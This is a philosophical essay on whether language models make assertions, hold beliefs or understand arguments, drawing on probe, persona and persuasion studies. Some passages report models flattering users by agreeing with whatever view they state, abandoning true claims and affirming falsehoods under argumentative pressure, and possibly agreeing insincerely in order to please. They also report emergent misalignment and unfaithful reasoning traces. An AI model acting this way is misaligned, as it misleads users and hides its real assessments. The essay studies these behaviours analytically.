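The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true but are absurd to assert. One is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true of someone in a windowless room. But a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, because then she isn't asserting it.

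In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's sentences to test whether models take the speech act into account. They built the sentences from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked 12 models (eleven open-weight models from three families, and Claude Haiku 5.5) whether it made sense for a speaker named Robin to say them. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not raise acceptance in any family, so the models were not simply recognising a memorised phrase.

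In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. Compared with ordinary assertion, this raised the models' acceptance of her remark by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When the first half of Robin's remark was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models were therefore responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

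Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats interpretation as a calculation. It starts with a literal listener, who considers only whether a sentence is true:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × truth of the sentence in that situation,

where truth is 1 or 0. The table applies this to the sentence about rain in four situations.

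| Situation | Is the sentence true? | Literal listener's probability | Can Robin sensibly say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining. Robin has seen the rain and believes it. | No | 0 | No |
| It is raining. Robin has no evidence and no view. | Yes | 1/2 | No |
| It is raining. Robin has good evidence of this, but a feeling makes her believe it is dry. | Yes | 1/2 | Yes |
| It is dry, and Robin knows this. She reads "It is raining" from a worksheet. | No | 0 | Yes |

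If the four situations are equally likely beforehand, each has a probability of 1/4. Multiplying by 1 where the sentence is true and by 0 where it is false leaves 1/4 for each of the two situations where it is raining and Robin has no belief that it is, and 0 for the others. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives the probabilities in the table. The literal listener is wrong to include the situation where Robin has no evidence and to exclude the one where Robin is reading aloud.

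A better listener considers when a speaker would say the sentence. People may read out a false sentence, so the listener has to allow for the worksheet case. If speakers should assert only what their evidence justifies, the listener can rule out the case where Robin has no evidence, but not the case where she has good evidence and doesn't believe what she says. A rule to assert only what one believes would rule out that second case too.

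Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in twelve situations and, separately, which situations she might be in when she said something. Most models followed the rule about belief when predicting what she would say, but often ignored it when interpreting her. When they reasoned before answering, they accepted Moore's sentence in 27 to 58 per cent (depending on the model family) of the situations where they themselves predicted Robin would never say it. Their reasoning traces may explain this. When the sentence came without further context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of the traces by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. In none did they work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs.

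The models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, as Zheng and colleagues conclude. This gives Tiehen some support, because the models reached largely correct judgements, apparently without reasoning about a mind. However, the open-weight models were fairly small, with at most 36 billion weights, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The study also compared the models with an ideal listener, and people might be inconsistent on the same task. It tested how models interpret someone else's assertions, so it can't show whether they make their own.

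### Sincere and performative speech

Developers want models to be honest but also able to write fiction, so they need a working rule about assertion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. In a performative assertion, both sides know that the words don't directly express the speaker's own views. Persuasive essays written to order and role-play set up by the user are both performative, so a false claim in either is not a lie. The constitution also allows a model to explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it.

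OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, reaches a similar result, but its rule depends on what the user has asked for, whereas Anthropic's depends on the kind of speech. By default, a model should not mislead the user, either by saying false things or by deliberately leaving out important ones. The user can override this default with explicit instructions.

Such rules don't prove that models assert anything, because a supporter of the fiction view could treat them as rules of the game. But if developers train models to follow them, a model's sincere answers plausibly acquire the descriptive function that Butlin and Viebahn require for assertion. The rules also depend on context that is easily lost. The user who asked for a persuasive essay knows it is performative, but someone who later finds it online may not.

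### What a summary asserts

A summary resembles the explanation of a religious teaching, but it isn't wholly performative, because a user who asked for one will take what it says about the paper as sincere. Moore's paradox offers a way to find out what a sentence in a summary asserts, which is to add a denial of belief and see whether the result is absurd:

- "Nelson argues that a moral conclusion can follow from factual premises, but I don't believe that it can." This is perfectly sensible, and Pigden could say it.
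- "Nelson argues that a moral conclusion can follow from factual premises, but I don't believe that Nelson argues this." This is absurd, because the speaker has just asserted that Nelson does.

Even if models can make assertions, a model that faithfully summarises an argument and attributes its claims with a neutral verb like "argues" asserts only that the author argues this way. The same applies if a company asserts the summary through the model, or if the summary is a prop until a person adopts it, because the sentence is still about what Nelson argues. Disagreement about machine assertion matters more when the summary is wrong. Anyone who has asserted the false claim that Nelson wrote "most" ought to retract it, whereas if nobody has asserted it, the sentence only needs correcting.

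## Whether a model believes the conclusion it reports

People can assert things they don't believe, as Bertie did when he told Aunt Dahlia that Madeline had gone to London. They can also believe a claim they merely report. Either Nelson or Pigden could have written the neutral summary of the Aunt Dahlia argument, so we can't tell from its wording what its writer believes. A model that produces it might believe the conclusion, reject it or have no view. To find out which, we need some idea of what it would mean for a model to believe anything.

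### Three accounts of belief

Suppose Aunt Dahlia sends for the vicar, orders a cake and hides Bertie's train ticket. The easiest explanation is that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and wants him to do what he ought. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the success of that explanation is enough for her to have the belief. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a version of this view to language models, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

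Dispositionalists hold that someone believes a claim if they are disposed to behave as if it were true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this view as a close relative of interpretationism, since both look for evidence in behaviour. For a dispositionalist, the relevant behaviour includes what a model would do in situations that haven't come up. A model that believes the Aunt Dahlia argument is valid should, other things being equal, mark a student wrong for calling it invalid.

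For representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that looking for beliefs in internal states makes particular sense for models. An economist can measure a person's confidence by offering a bet, but a model can't collect winnings, and money may not motivate it. But researchers with access to a model's weights can inspect and alter everything it computes.

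Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like internal state, all of them matters of degree. For accuracy, the sentences it marks as true must mostly be true, on subjects where the model should know the answer. For coherence, it must give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same truth value, and give a sentence and its negation opposite values. For uniformity, the same kind of state must mark truth for cities, numbers and every other subject. For use, the model must rely on the state when producing text. To check for use, a researcher could push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that state.

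### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based a test on the interpretationist idea, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's details and judged the risk of chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

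Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses to every case. Three were estimates of probability in different formats, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or whether to accept a bet at stated odds. They then assumed that a single number, *z*, lay behind all 16. For a decision *j*, the formula is

logit P(yes to *j*) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The number *z* lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief, for instance that this patient has the disease. The constants α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every patient. Since β must be positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely.

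Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the question of whether to test the patient. A model would then recommend the test about 16 per cent of the time if its *z* were 0.1, half the time if it were 0.2, and about 94 per cent of the time if it were 0.5. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In new cases, they either calculated *z* from the probability estimates and used it to predict the decisions, or calculated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates.

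This worked well for the strongest of the nine models they tested. They scored each prediction by how often it put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5, and the strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Weaker models did much worse and were more sensitive to wording, often needing a higher *z* before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this sensitivity. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

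A hospital risk calculator that applied 16 thresholds to one score would fit the formula perfectly, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist can answer that we don't need to attribute beliefs to a calculator to predict its output, whereas attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict their behaviour even in domains not used to fit the formula. But the test covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and nobody tries to persuade the model to change its answers.

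One could run a similar test on the Aunt Dahlia argument. The prompts might ask how likely the argument is to be valid, whether a student who calls it valid deserves the mark, and whether a journal should accept a paper that assumes it. If a single number *z* predicted the answers, an interpretationist would have some reason to say that the model had a view. Asking for a summary would not help, because a faithful summary should be the same whatever the value of *z*.

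### Models that play historical figures

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing anything about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether role-playing changes only what the model says or also what it treats as true. They used 15 personas: ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each persona, they compared false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

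They used three measures. For the first, they trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements to distinguish true from false using the model's internal activity. They scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. For the second, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, objected with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended the claim. For the third, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

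| Training | Shift in truth score | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After a model was fine-tuned on 300 sample answers in character, judges found it in character in 98.4 per cent of its answers to questions about its identity. Yet it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without stepping out of the role. It defended 64.9 per cent of the statements that the character would have accepted and that are still true, so a general tendency to back down doesn't explain the withdrawals.

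For the deeper character training, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a short "constitution" describing each character's voice and worldview. They trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the constitution, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. These models defended the character's errors much more often. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

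Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The last row of the table involves no historical characters, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The +0.28 shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them. The 56 per cent figure is for 390 false statements of 13 kinds.

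The two behavioural measures and the probe don't rank the methods the same way. Character training made models defend false claims about as much as emergent misalignment did, but it shifted the truth score much less. A dispositionalist might say that the character-trained Darwin believes in the aether, while a representationalist would hesitate. On either account, a model with only the lighter training hardly believes in it. So if a user asks a model to present the Aunt Dahlia argument in Nelson's voice, the sentence "I have closed the gap between 'is' and 'ought'" is very weak evidence that the model agrees.

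### What a truth probe detects

Even before persona fine-tuning, the false statements that the characters would have accepted had an average truth score of about 0.38, more than a third of the way to "true". This is probably because many of them sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

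Herrmann and Levinstein explain why this problem is hard to avoid. To train a probe, researchers need sentences that everyone agrees are true or false. In such sentences, truth nearly always coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would get the same results. In earlier work, they tested a probe that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

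Later probes have done better. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four criteria and found that large models did well on accuracy and use, because altering the states the probes identified reliably changed the models' behaviour. The models did moderately well on coherence. Probes trained on varied data found a truth direction that was consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity.

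Uniformity across domains matters most when the conclusion is philosophical. Herrmann and Levinstein note that claims such as "humans have free will" can't appear in a probe's test set, because there is no agreed answer to score against. The same is true of "an 'ought' can follow from an 'is'". To test whether a model believes that claim, a researcher would have to train a probe on claims about cities and arithmetic and assume that it also works for metaethics. A high score could mean that the model represents the claim as true, or only that the claim resembles sentences in textbooks.

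Even a good probe can disagree with the model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the two in six open-weight models, before and after post-training. Probes were good at telling whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The models' answers were not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made these answers worse. Probes were nearly perfect in every model at telling whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered badly on these statements, but here post-training corrected their answers.

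Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion counts information in a model as a belief only if it affects what the model does. So when a probe's result differs from the model's answer, the probe has not necessarily revealed what the model really believes. Laubrock's results support the more limited conclusion that post-training can change a model's answer to a question while leaving the relevant internal information largely unchanged. A model might therefore start or stop "agreeing" with Nelson after post-training without any change in how it represents the argument.

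### Models that gave up the shape of the Earth

People protect some beliefs much more than others. Someone who hears that a friend has moved to Germany will update their address book, but if they hear a clever argument that the Earth is flat, they will suspect the argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether language models protect any beliefs this way. They told models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models rejected these claims at first, and the researchers then pressed them for up to 20 turns.

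None of the challenges contained evidence about the Earth or Spain. Some appealed to friendship and trust, some used general scepticism, such as the argument that a model can't verify its sources and so can't be sure of anything, and others exploited what the model had already conceded. All eight models from October 2025 gave way on every claim, typically within three to eight turns. Eight successors from February 2026 resisted emotional appeals better but eventually gave way to the sceptical arguments. They first conceded an abstract point, such as that their confidence is only a statistical weight, and then applied it to the claim itself.

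"Gave way" means that a model either affirmed the falsehood, as DeepSeek Reasoner did when it declared that the Earth is flat, or suspended judgement about the truth. The main results don't distinguish between these outcomes, and a model counted as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five repeated conversations. Suspending judgement after a long discussion of scepticism doesn't clearly show that one never believed anything. Hume argued himself into similar doubts, but reported that they looked cold and ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon.

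Sokol and colleagues didn't run the test on people. They predict that people would more often keep the belief while admitting they couldn't answer the argument, which no model did. That seems likely for a belief like 2 + 2 = 4. They excluded answers that a model explicitly presented as hypothetical, but they recognise that a model may still have been accommodating the user rather than changing its mind. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

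Even if models have no core beliefs, they could still have ordinary ones. A view about "is" and "ought" should be open to argument, so even Nelson should be able to imagine giving it up. The study is more useful as a warning about relying on what models say in conversation. If a user can talk a model out of arithmetic without offering any evidence against it, then talking a model into agreeing with Nelson shows little about what the model believes.

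### Weights, conversation or persona

So far "the model" has stood for whatever might hold the belief, but that could be the weights, a conversation or a persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. The term lets him leave open whether these are real beliefs, though Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will have to decide eventually.

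Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the reasons for looking beyond weights and hardware. Weights don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in several states, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. This differs from Chalmers's thread if the service changes models halfway through. Suppose one model reads Nelson's paper and says it is convinced, and another takes over. For Chalmers, the user is still talking to the same thing, but on the virtual instance view, the user is now talking to something new that has a record of its predecessor's opinion.

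Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing that could hold beliefs lasts through a conversation with a language model. In his view, only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of processing to the next, so the character that users seem to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) call this position illusionism about characters. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries forward far more information than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of stored information about the earlier tokens. This shows that the processing steps are closely connected, but not that the connections amount to a mind.

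The belief might instead belong to a persona. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, a language model learns during pretraining to take on the character of whoever is writing a text. After post-training, it predicts by default what the helpful assistant would say. On this view, "I agree with Nelson" expresses the assistant's opinion, if it expresses anyone's. In an exchange on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says he suspects that much talk of personas comes from trying to find one set of beliefs for a whole model. He would rather assign beliefs to each conversation separately.

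Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. Each model's weights stayed the same, so part of what looks like a belief seems to form within the conversation. But estimates from one conversation also helped to predict decisions in another, so part of it is shared across conversations.

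The answer may therefore depend on the belief. The weights supply the fact that Paris is in France in nearly any conversation, whichever persona the model adopts. The role-play study found that lightly training a model to play Darwin leaves its representation of the facts almost unchanged. A verdict on Nelson's paper is more likely to belong to the conversation in which the model read it. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that we believe only what we could revise given strong evidence. The weights don't change once training is over, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation. If Helton is right, that is another reason to attribute such a verdict to the conversation rather than to the weights.

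### What "yes, I agree" is worth

Suppose a user writes, "Nelson's argument seems right to me. Do you agree?", and the model says yes. Sokol and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whatever position the user expresses, probably because raters preferred agreeable answers. How much the "yes" is worth depends on how much more likely it is from a model that holds the belief than from one that doesn't:

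odds of belief after "yes" = odds before × P(yes | belief) ÷ P(yes | no belief).

In an invented example, a model says that Nelson was right 95 per cent of the time if it believes so, and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Someone who hears this answer should raise their estimate that the model believes it only from 50 to 54 per cent. If a neutral question reduced the second figure to 20 per cent, the same answer would raise the estimate to 83 per cent. It is therefore worth asking in a new conversation without revealing one's own opinion, and in a further one while pretending to hold the opposite view. A model that agrees with both the asker's real view and the opposite one has given no evidence about the argument.

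Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model whose answers shift like this might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Its inconsistency would then be evidence that it is insincere, not that it has no beliefs. It could say "yes, I agree" while believing that Nelson was wrong.

Training a model to be neutral causes the reverse problem, because the model may answer "philosophers disagree" whether or not it has a view. The answer is then about equally likely either way, so it is little evidence that the model has no opinion. Similarly, a judge who declines to discuss politics may still have political opinions.

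Sometimes training is meant to produce endorsement. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution for the model and hopes that Claude will endorse the values in it. The company acknowledges in the document that this training shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right.

One reply is that human convictions have causes too. Most people who endorse their parents' values would have endorsed others if they had grown up elsewhere. G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while Harvard graduates mostly rejected it. We don't conclude from this that they didn't believe what they said.

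This reply is right that a trained endorsement can be genuine. Sokol and colleagues point out that a commitment from post-training could in principle be as central as one from pretraining. But Anthropic's remark is about whether the endorsement is evidence that the constitution is right. On that question, the comparison with people supports the company's caution, because a pupil's loyalty to a school is not much evidence that the school is good. Cohen also found it disturbing that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard.

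Training can also be fitted to the test more closely than upbringing can. Upbringing gives people habits and reasons, and they later meet others who disagree, but it rarely prepares them for the exact question someone will use to find out what they think. A developer can train a model on the sentence "I endorse these values", and the sentence then shows little except that the training worked. The character training in the role-play study also began with a constitution, but it changed what the models defended and how they reasoned as well as what they said about themselves. That makes it more like an upbringing, although the resulting beliefs were false.

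### Marks of endorsement

If the origin of a model's "yes" doesn't settle whether it endorses a conclusion, its later behaviour can help, because one mark of endorsement is a stable verdict. A model that endorses the Aunt Dahlia argument should give roughly the same verdict if the user rewords the question, changes the names or claims to be a devoted follower of Hume. The verdict can still vary between conversations, since a model that has just read Pigden's reply has a reason to change it.

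Another sign that a model believes a conclusion is that it defends the conclusion when challenged. It should not back down when told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", because that disagreement is not new information. It should give more weight to the objection that the truth premise is a disguised moral claim, and hardly any to the objection that the belief premise contains the word "ought". Resistance alone is weak evidence of belief, since developers can train a model to resist pressure just as they can train it to agree. Sokol and colleagues propose checking whether the resistance extends to kinds of pressure that the model was not trained to withstand.

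The third mark is that the model uses the conclusion in its reasoning, which is the hardest mark to produce by training a model on a few approved sentences. Suppose a user, without mentioning Nelson, asks the model to check a new paper that relies on the premise that no set of facts could entail a duty. A model that endorses Nelson's conclusion should object to the premise, but one that has merely said "yes, I agree" may not. Using a conclusion also requires understanding some of what follows from it, so a model that fails this test may not understand the argument well enough to endorse it.

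## What understanding an argument consists in

A model that says "yes, I agree" but can't use Nelson's conclusion may understand Nelson's argument no better than the layman understood the Aunt Dahlia argument when he took his philosopher friend's word that it was valid. If the friend is reliable and the argument really is valid, the layman plausibly knows that it is valid, but he doesn't understand why.

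### Knowing that an argument works

Knowledge can come in isolated pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that people can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding seems to require a grasp of how things are connected. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. She then knows the cause, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's gravity does this.

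Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a way to put the difference in symbols:

knowing why *p*: ∃*t* K(*t* : *p*)

understanding why *p*: ∃*t*<sub>1</sub> ∃*t*<sub>2</sub> K(*t*<sub>2</sub> : (*t*<sub>1</sub> : *p*))

The layman may know that Bertie's duty follows from the premises because Aunt Dahlia is never wrong. To understand the argument, he also needs to know why her never being wrong makes the duty follow. The explanation is that a belief can't be true unless what is believed is so.

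Understanding comes in degrees, so Wei's own logic adds further levels without limit. A child who says that gravity keeps the Earth going round the Sun understands this well enough for a classroom but not for an astrophysics seminar. A model might understand the Aunt Dahlia argument well enough to pass a first-year logic exam but not to referee Pigden's reply to it.

Testimony passes on knowledge more easily than it passes on understanding. Someone who hears that the next train leaves at 4.15 now knows it, but a teacher who explains diabetes can't be as sure that her students will understand it. Linda Zagzebski thinks this is because people have to grasp connections for themselves. Alison Hills thinks understanding is an ability, and telling people how to do something rarely makes them able to do it.

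Stephen Grimm objects that if you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once. That seems right, but the one-word answer works only because you already know how traffic delays people. A logic student might need one sentence about the Aunt Dahlia argument, while the layman might need a whole afternoon. Almost everything a language model learns comes from what people have written, which is a kind of testimony. That doesn't rule out understanding, but we have to ask whether the model has also acquired the abilities that let a listener use what she hears.

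Understanding an argument might also depend on how one came to grasp it. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth. He thinks she could understand the history despite this luck, while Pritchard requires a reliable source or method. On Kvanvig's view, then, a model could understand an argument it had learned from unreliable web pages, provided it grasped the connections correctly.

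### Hills's six abilities

Hills's account is about understanding why something is so, such as why it is right to give money to charity. A person could accept on someone's word that it is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. This person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control, which consists of six abilities: following an explanation, giving one in your own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, supplying the reasons when given the conclusion, and doing each of the last two in similar but different cases.

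The account needs a small adjustment for arguments, because Hills is concerned with understanding why something true is true. Pigden rejects the conclusion of an argument he understands, but he understands why it is supposed to follow. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* avoids the problem differently, by denying that understanding requires a correct representation, as long as one can manipulate the representation to serve the interests at hand. The small adjustment is enough for the tasks below.

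| Ability | Task on the Aunt Dahlia argument | Does a summary exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Choose between two explanations of why the conclusion follows: that whatever an infallible person believes is so, or that the belief premise contains an "ought" | Perhaps, if the source explains the step |
| Explain in one's own words | Explain the step to a child, using a different example | Partly |
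| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Read the two premises alone and say what follows about Bertie | No, the source states it |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Change "all her beliefs are true" to "most" or "none" and say what follows | No |
| Supply the reasons for the conclusion | "Aunt Dahlia is never wrong, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline." Say what the speaker has left out | No, the source states them |
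| Supply the reasons for a similar conclusion | "Aunt Dahlia is never wrong, so Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline." Say what she might believe | No |

The first task shows the mistake Claude Opus 4 made when it accepted the objection about the word "ought" in the belief premise. If we change "all" to "most", that premise still contains "ought" but the conclusion no longer follows, so the word can't be what makes the original argument valid.

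With "most", nothing follows for certain. If Aunt Dahlia is right nine times out of ten, and we have no reason to think this belief is unusual, then it is 90 per cent likely that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. If most of her mistakes concern her nephew's love life, that is much less likely. With "none", it follows that Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline, but not that he ought to stay away from her, because he may be free to do either.

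In the last task, Aunt Dahlia would have to believe that Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline, or something that implies it. A hasty reader may make a similar mistake here and answer that she doesn't believe he ought to marry Madeline. That isn't enough, because someone who is never wrong may still have no opinion on many things.

Summarising an argument mainly uses the ability to restate it in other words, and may not use even that ability fully. The invented summary at the start includes the claim that the two premises together imply Bertie's duty, but doesn't explain why. A summariser could write that claim just from reading in the source that the argument is valid.

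Some philosophers think Hills overstates the importance of these abilities. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argue that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, such as being able to tell when a traffic light changes. Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from their own experience. *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* (2019) replies that Sliwa's reduction of understanding to knowledge leads to an infinite regress. Experience may well matter for knowing what it is to owe someone marriage, but it is hard to see why it would matter for knowing what follows from "most". Whichever side is right, a person who fails the six tasks doesn't understand the argument well.

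### A short rule that yields many answers

The six tasks are only samples, and someone could memorise the answers to all of them. Daniel Wilkenfeld knew a student who memorised an entire proof before a logic exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician needs only the structure of the proof, the rules of the system and some general know-how to rebuild the rest.

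In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Wilkenfeld concludes that this is what understanding is. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation that is more compact. Wilkenfeld borrows a measure of compactness from information theory, the minimum description length, which is the smallest possible value of

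length of the rule + length of the data when described with the rule's help.

The short rule "alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0" can generate a list of a million digits. For the Aunt Dahlia argument, the short rule is that a belief is true only if what is believed is so. The answers to all six tasks, and to many others, follow from this rule and ordinary logic.

Wilkenfeld means this sort of compression to be in how a person represents the subject, and its value depends on what she can rebuild from it. A summary is a compressed text, but it isn't good evidence of this compression, because someone can memorise a two-sentence summary just as the student memorised the proof. We would learn more by giving a model the two sentences without the paper and asking it to reconstruct the steps and deal with objections.

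Wilkenfeld's account is about people. He notes that a computer could store a proof efficiently by spotting patterns in its symbols, but that this would help hardly any human understand the proof. So a model that compresses text doesn't necessarily understand what the text is about. Wilkenfeld also doesn't credit people with the work their calculators do, though he does credit a scientist with knowing what to ask a computer and what sort of result to expect. By the same reasoning, a model that sends the Aunt Dahlia argument to a proof checker doesn't understand the argument merely because it gets the right verdict back. Putting the argument into a form that the checker can test would be better evidence that the model understands it.

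An earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld 2013), ties understanding to having a mental representation that one can manipulate usefully. Grimm similarly proposes that understanding how causes work in a system requires something like a map with adjustable parts, so that one can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A map of the Aunt Dahlia argument would have a setting for what she believes and another for how many of her beliefs are true. On this view, a model understands the argument if it has an internal state that works like such a map and uses it to answer. Good answers to the "most" and "none" questions suggest that it does, and researchers can look for the map directly by examining the model's internal activity.

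On these accounts, arguments are easier for a model to understand than many other subjects. Jaegwon Kim distinguished grasping logical relations among the claims one accepts from grasping real connections in the world, such as the one between damp air and rusting metal. One may doubt that a system trained mostly on text can grasp real connections. But an argument consists of claims and the relations between them, and a reader can see what follows from the claim that Aunt Dahlia is infallible without having met her.

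### Giving and asking for reasons

In Robert Brandom's inferentialism, understanding consists in taking part in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that the players keep score of one another's commitments and of whether they are entitled to them. Suppose Uncle Tom says that his wife is never wrong and that she thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A competent listener will count him as committed to the conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, though he hasn't said so. If he then says that Bertie may do as he likes, the listener can tell him to give up one of his claims. If he can't say how he knows that his wife is never wrong, he is still committed to the conclusion but not entitled to it.

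Models can make many of these moves in conversation. Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that this isn't enough, because behaving as a rule requires is different from following it. Adults who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas training feedback, according to Sambrotta, only adjusts a model's statistical patterns. Sambrotta concludes that a model simulates the game without taking part in it, and that its output could not show otherwise, however good it was.

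Part of this argument infers what a system can do from how it was trained, a step Millière and Buckner warned against. A model trained to predict words may still have learned which claims exclude which. The other part is about status, and it fits assertion better than understanding. Suppose two identical models handle every variation of the Aunt Dahlia argument equally well, but only one works in an office where people hold it to what it says. It would be odd if only that one understood the argument. An inferentialist could accept this odd result, or could say it is enough that others can correct the model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think models plausibly meet that weaker condition.

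A model that only summarises an argument does little in the game of giving and asking for reasons. When it writes "Nelson argues that a duty follows from facts", it attributes a commitment to Nelson, but leaves others to ask for reasons and object to them. The model has to do more of this when it answers follow-up questions.

### Conscious grasp

People often describe understanding as seeing that something follows, and some think this seeing must be conscious. Searle's Chinese room is persuasive largely because the man has no such experience when he handles Chinese sentences. If understanding requires conscious experience, a model could pass every test on the Aunt Dahlia argument without understanding it, and we would need to know whether the model is conscious before we could say whether it understands.

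Zagzebski holds the milder, similar-sounding view that understanding is transparent to the person who has it, and ties this to being able to state one's reasons. We accept that a worker who sorts chicks by sex may know which are female without being able to say how. It would be strange, though, to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain anything about it. We can test a model's ability to state reasons, at least by behaviour, although the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its answer.

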